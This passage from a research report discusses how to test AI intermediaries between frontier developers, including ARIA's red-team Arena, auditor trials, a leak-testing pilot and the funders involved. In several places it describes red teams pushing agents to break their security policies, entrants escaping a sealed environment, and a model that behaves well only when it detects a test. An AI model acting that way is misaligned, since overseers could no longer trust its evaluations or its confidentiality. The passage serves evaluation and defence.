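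If 300 independent attacks all failed, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 failed attacks with no successes. Even a 1 per cent success rate is dangerous if a developer can keep trying, since 100 attempts would give the developer a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

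The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, plans a competition with similar rules. Under the design in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), each AI agent in the "Arena" receives a task and a security policy, such as a list of facts it must not reveal. Red teams' only aim is to make other agents break their policies. An agent that refuses to deal with anyone, like a mediator that always reports "no deal", leaks nothing but is useless, so the organisers would score agents on both usefulness and security.

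The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, shared among the active challenges, and £1 million for each season. ARIA wants the results, including transcripts, to be public because it thinks only open scrutiny can make such tools secure. The organisers also have to defend the Arena itself, since entrants might attack it by escaping its sealed environment, stealing other teams' strategies or flooding the rankings with fake contestants.

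According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, agents in the Arena will run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines in a physical space in the UK. This will test how well each agent protects its own side, but not whether a neutral mediator can resist both sides at once. ARIA wants outsiders to be able to propose challenges, so researchers could propose one that tests a mediator in this way.

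A prize competition can also miss weaknesses, because someone who finds one can either report it for a prize or save it for a real negotiation. A developer that expected to use the same intermediary in a billion-dollar dispute would have good reason to save it. A competition that finds no weaknesses is therefore weaker evidence about the intermediary's security than one that finds some.

### Old records, real cases and fake offices

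Forethought suggests first trying an AI auditor on documents from past scandals, where investigators have already established what happened. One candidate is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its internal emails later became public. The auditor would read them alongside the company's public statements and list the contradictions. Researchers would then count how many of the known deceptions it found.

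Today's language models were trained on a great deal of text about Enron and could describe the fraud without using the company's emails. Researchers would have to disguise the company or use records released after the model's training. They would also need records from honest companies to measure how often the model makes false accusations.

Another limit is that Enron's managers did not write their emails to fool an AI auditor. Forethought notes that claims are substantially harder to check when an institution manipulates the records it hands over, and that confidential monitoring would have to work even then. In a second round, researchers could pay people to rewrite the old records to mislead the auditor, then see whether it still found the truth.

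The inspectors general who oversee US government agencies could test the idea on current records, because they already have legal access to documents that agencies withhold from the public. Forethought proposes a tool that checks whether an agency has a valid reason for withholding each document, without the document leaving the inspector's system. An auditor would need the same skill to judge whether a developer had redacted a report to protect a trade secret or to hide a violation.

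Forethought proposes trialling an AI arbitrator alongside a human one. An arbitration firm or a group of willing organisations could supply the cases, perhaps with charitable funding. Disputes that take place entirely online would be easier to start with, because the system would not have to establish what happened in the physical world.

Agreement with the human arbitrator is a poor measure by itself, since experienced arbitrators also disagree with each other. A better design would give each case to two human arbitrators as well as the AI system. If the two arbitrators agreed in 80 per cent of cases and the system agreed with each of them in only 60 per cent, the system would not be ready. With 200 cases, the margin of error on an 80 per cent agreement rate would be about 5.5 percentage points. But the parties would aim their arguments at the person whose decision counted, so the trial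 would be a weak test of how the system handles attempts to manipulate it.

Forethought's proposed detector of counterfeit environments is meant to catch a different kind of cheating, in which a developer gives the auditor convincing false records. To test it, a software company could supply its real records and a copy from which another team had removed every trace of one project. The auditor would inspect one version, chosen at random, and say whether it was genuine. An auditor who guessed would be right half the time. About 85 trials, each with different records, would be enough to distinguish a true success rate of 65 per cent from guessing.

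If an AI system proves able to tell real records from fake ones, it can probably also tell a real negotiation from a test, and behave well only in the test. Researchers should therefore measure both abilities in the same model, to see whether systems that are better at auditing are also harder to audit.

### Exercises with people from rival developers

Staff from two or more frontier developers could spend a day negotiating a pacing deal between imaginary companies. This could show which facts a developer would refuse to share, which tests with students and online workers cannot do. Each team should include a researcher, a security specialist, a lawyer and someone who has managed a model release. The organisers would invent all the figures so that nobody revealed real plans to a competitor.

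Half the groups would use an AI mediator and half would negotiate directly. The most useful measures would be the information each team withheld from the mediator, the terms it rejected and the reasons it gave. Before and after the exercise, participants could confidentially rank four outcomes for their real employers: both sides pace, both race, only the rival races, or only their own company races. Their answers would be the first direct, though weak, evidence on whether developers see the race as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

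With so few groups, the outcomes would prove little. If five of six groups with a mediator reached a deal and only one of six without it did, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Volunteers would probably favour cooperation more than their colleagues do, and few would have the authority to delay a real model. The exercises would be more useful for finding reasons for refusal than for predicting acceptance.

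### A small pilot between two developers

A first pilot should use information that both developers would like to compare and that would do little harm if it leaked, such as incident reports about misbehaving models. Each developer would put six months of these reports into a sealed environment, where an AI intermediary would answer two agreed questions: which types of incident both had seen, and whether either had seen a serious type that the other did not test for. The developers could instead compare their results on the same safety tests.

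Before the pilot, each developer would add 20 invented reports with distinctive details. If any of those details appeared in an answer or reached the other developer, the system would have leaked. If no details from the 40 reports did, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. A human reviewer at each company would also classify a sample of its own reports, and an outside reviewer bound to secrecy would compare the two samples to check the intermediary's matches.

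The developers would have to confirm that the approved program was running. Forethought suggests starting with a simple version of this problem, which is to show exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with both parties. If two companies with good engineers could not do this for one machine, an agreement covering whole data centres would be far from feasible.

The pilot would be most informative when an answer embarrassed one developer, for example by revealing that it had missed a serious danger. If that developer stayed in, it would show some willingness to accept unwelcome findings. But neither developer would gain much by cheating, and neither would have to slow down. The pilot could therefore show that the intermediary works as a tool, but not that it could sustain a pacing deal.

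### Who is doing this work

As of early December 2026, no known research programme is testing AI intermediaries between frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute helped run a contest to find models that hide their abilities, but it has no known public project on AI mediation between rivals. Several funders support related work.

ARIA's programme is the largest, at £49.8 million. In March it planned to launch the Arena in October 2026, but the launch has slipped to early 2027, so there are no competition results yet. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* call for further projects covers tools for negotiation and verifiable reporting. ARIA also paid for 14 short studies between December 2025 and February 2026, including one on adversarial games and another on benchmarks for automated mechanism design. Automated mechanism design uses software to devise rules that give people good reason to be honest.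 ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools, and describes theoretical work on whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and on models that learn to prove their own answers.

One of the seven is the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its £2.4 million grant on 9 November. CCTI hypothesises that AI agents that can check each other's claims with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without proofs, would not. Its example is a manufacturer that wants to know whether a new supplier is financially stable without seeing the supplier's accounts. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same claims with and without proofs and comparing how many deals they reach.

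The centre wants to do this without trusted intermediaries. If it succeeds, developers could prove some facts to each other directly and would need an AI auditor only for questions that require judgement.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks of many interacting AI agents. The foundation expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind would be a party to any pacing deal among the leading developers, so its rivals might want independent researchers to repeat any favourable result from the funded research.

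The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that includes two of the researchers behind *CoopEval*, one of the few relevant studies so far. The foundation is paying for a Harvard project on AI in humanitarian crisis negotiation, which runs until 2027. Aid workers may have to bargain with armed groups that distrust them, so the project could show how AI copes with higher stakes than a shopping dispute.

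Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* comes closest to asking for an intermediary. It invites prototypes that help people negotiate, or find and enforce deals that benefit both sides, or detect and punish deception. A team could use such a grant to build the mediator for the laboratory race, which needs no cooperation from any developer.
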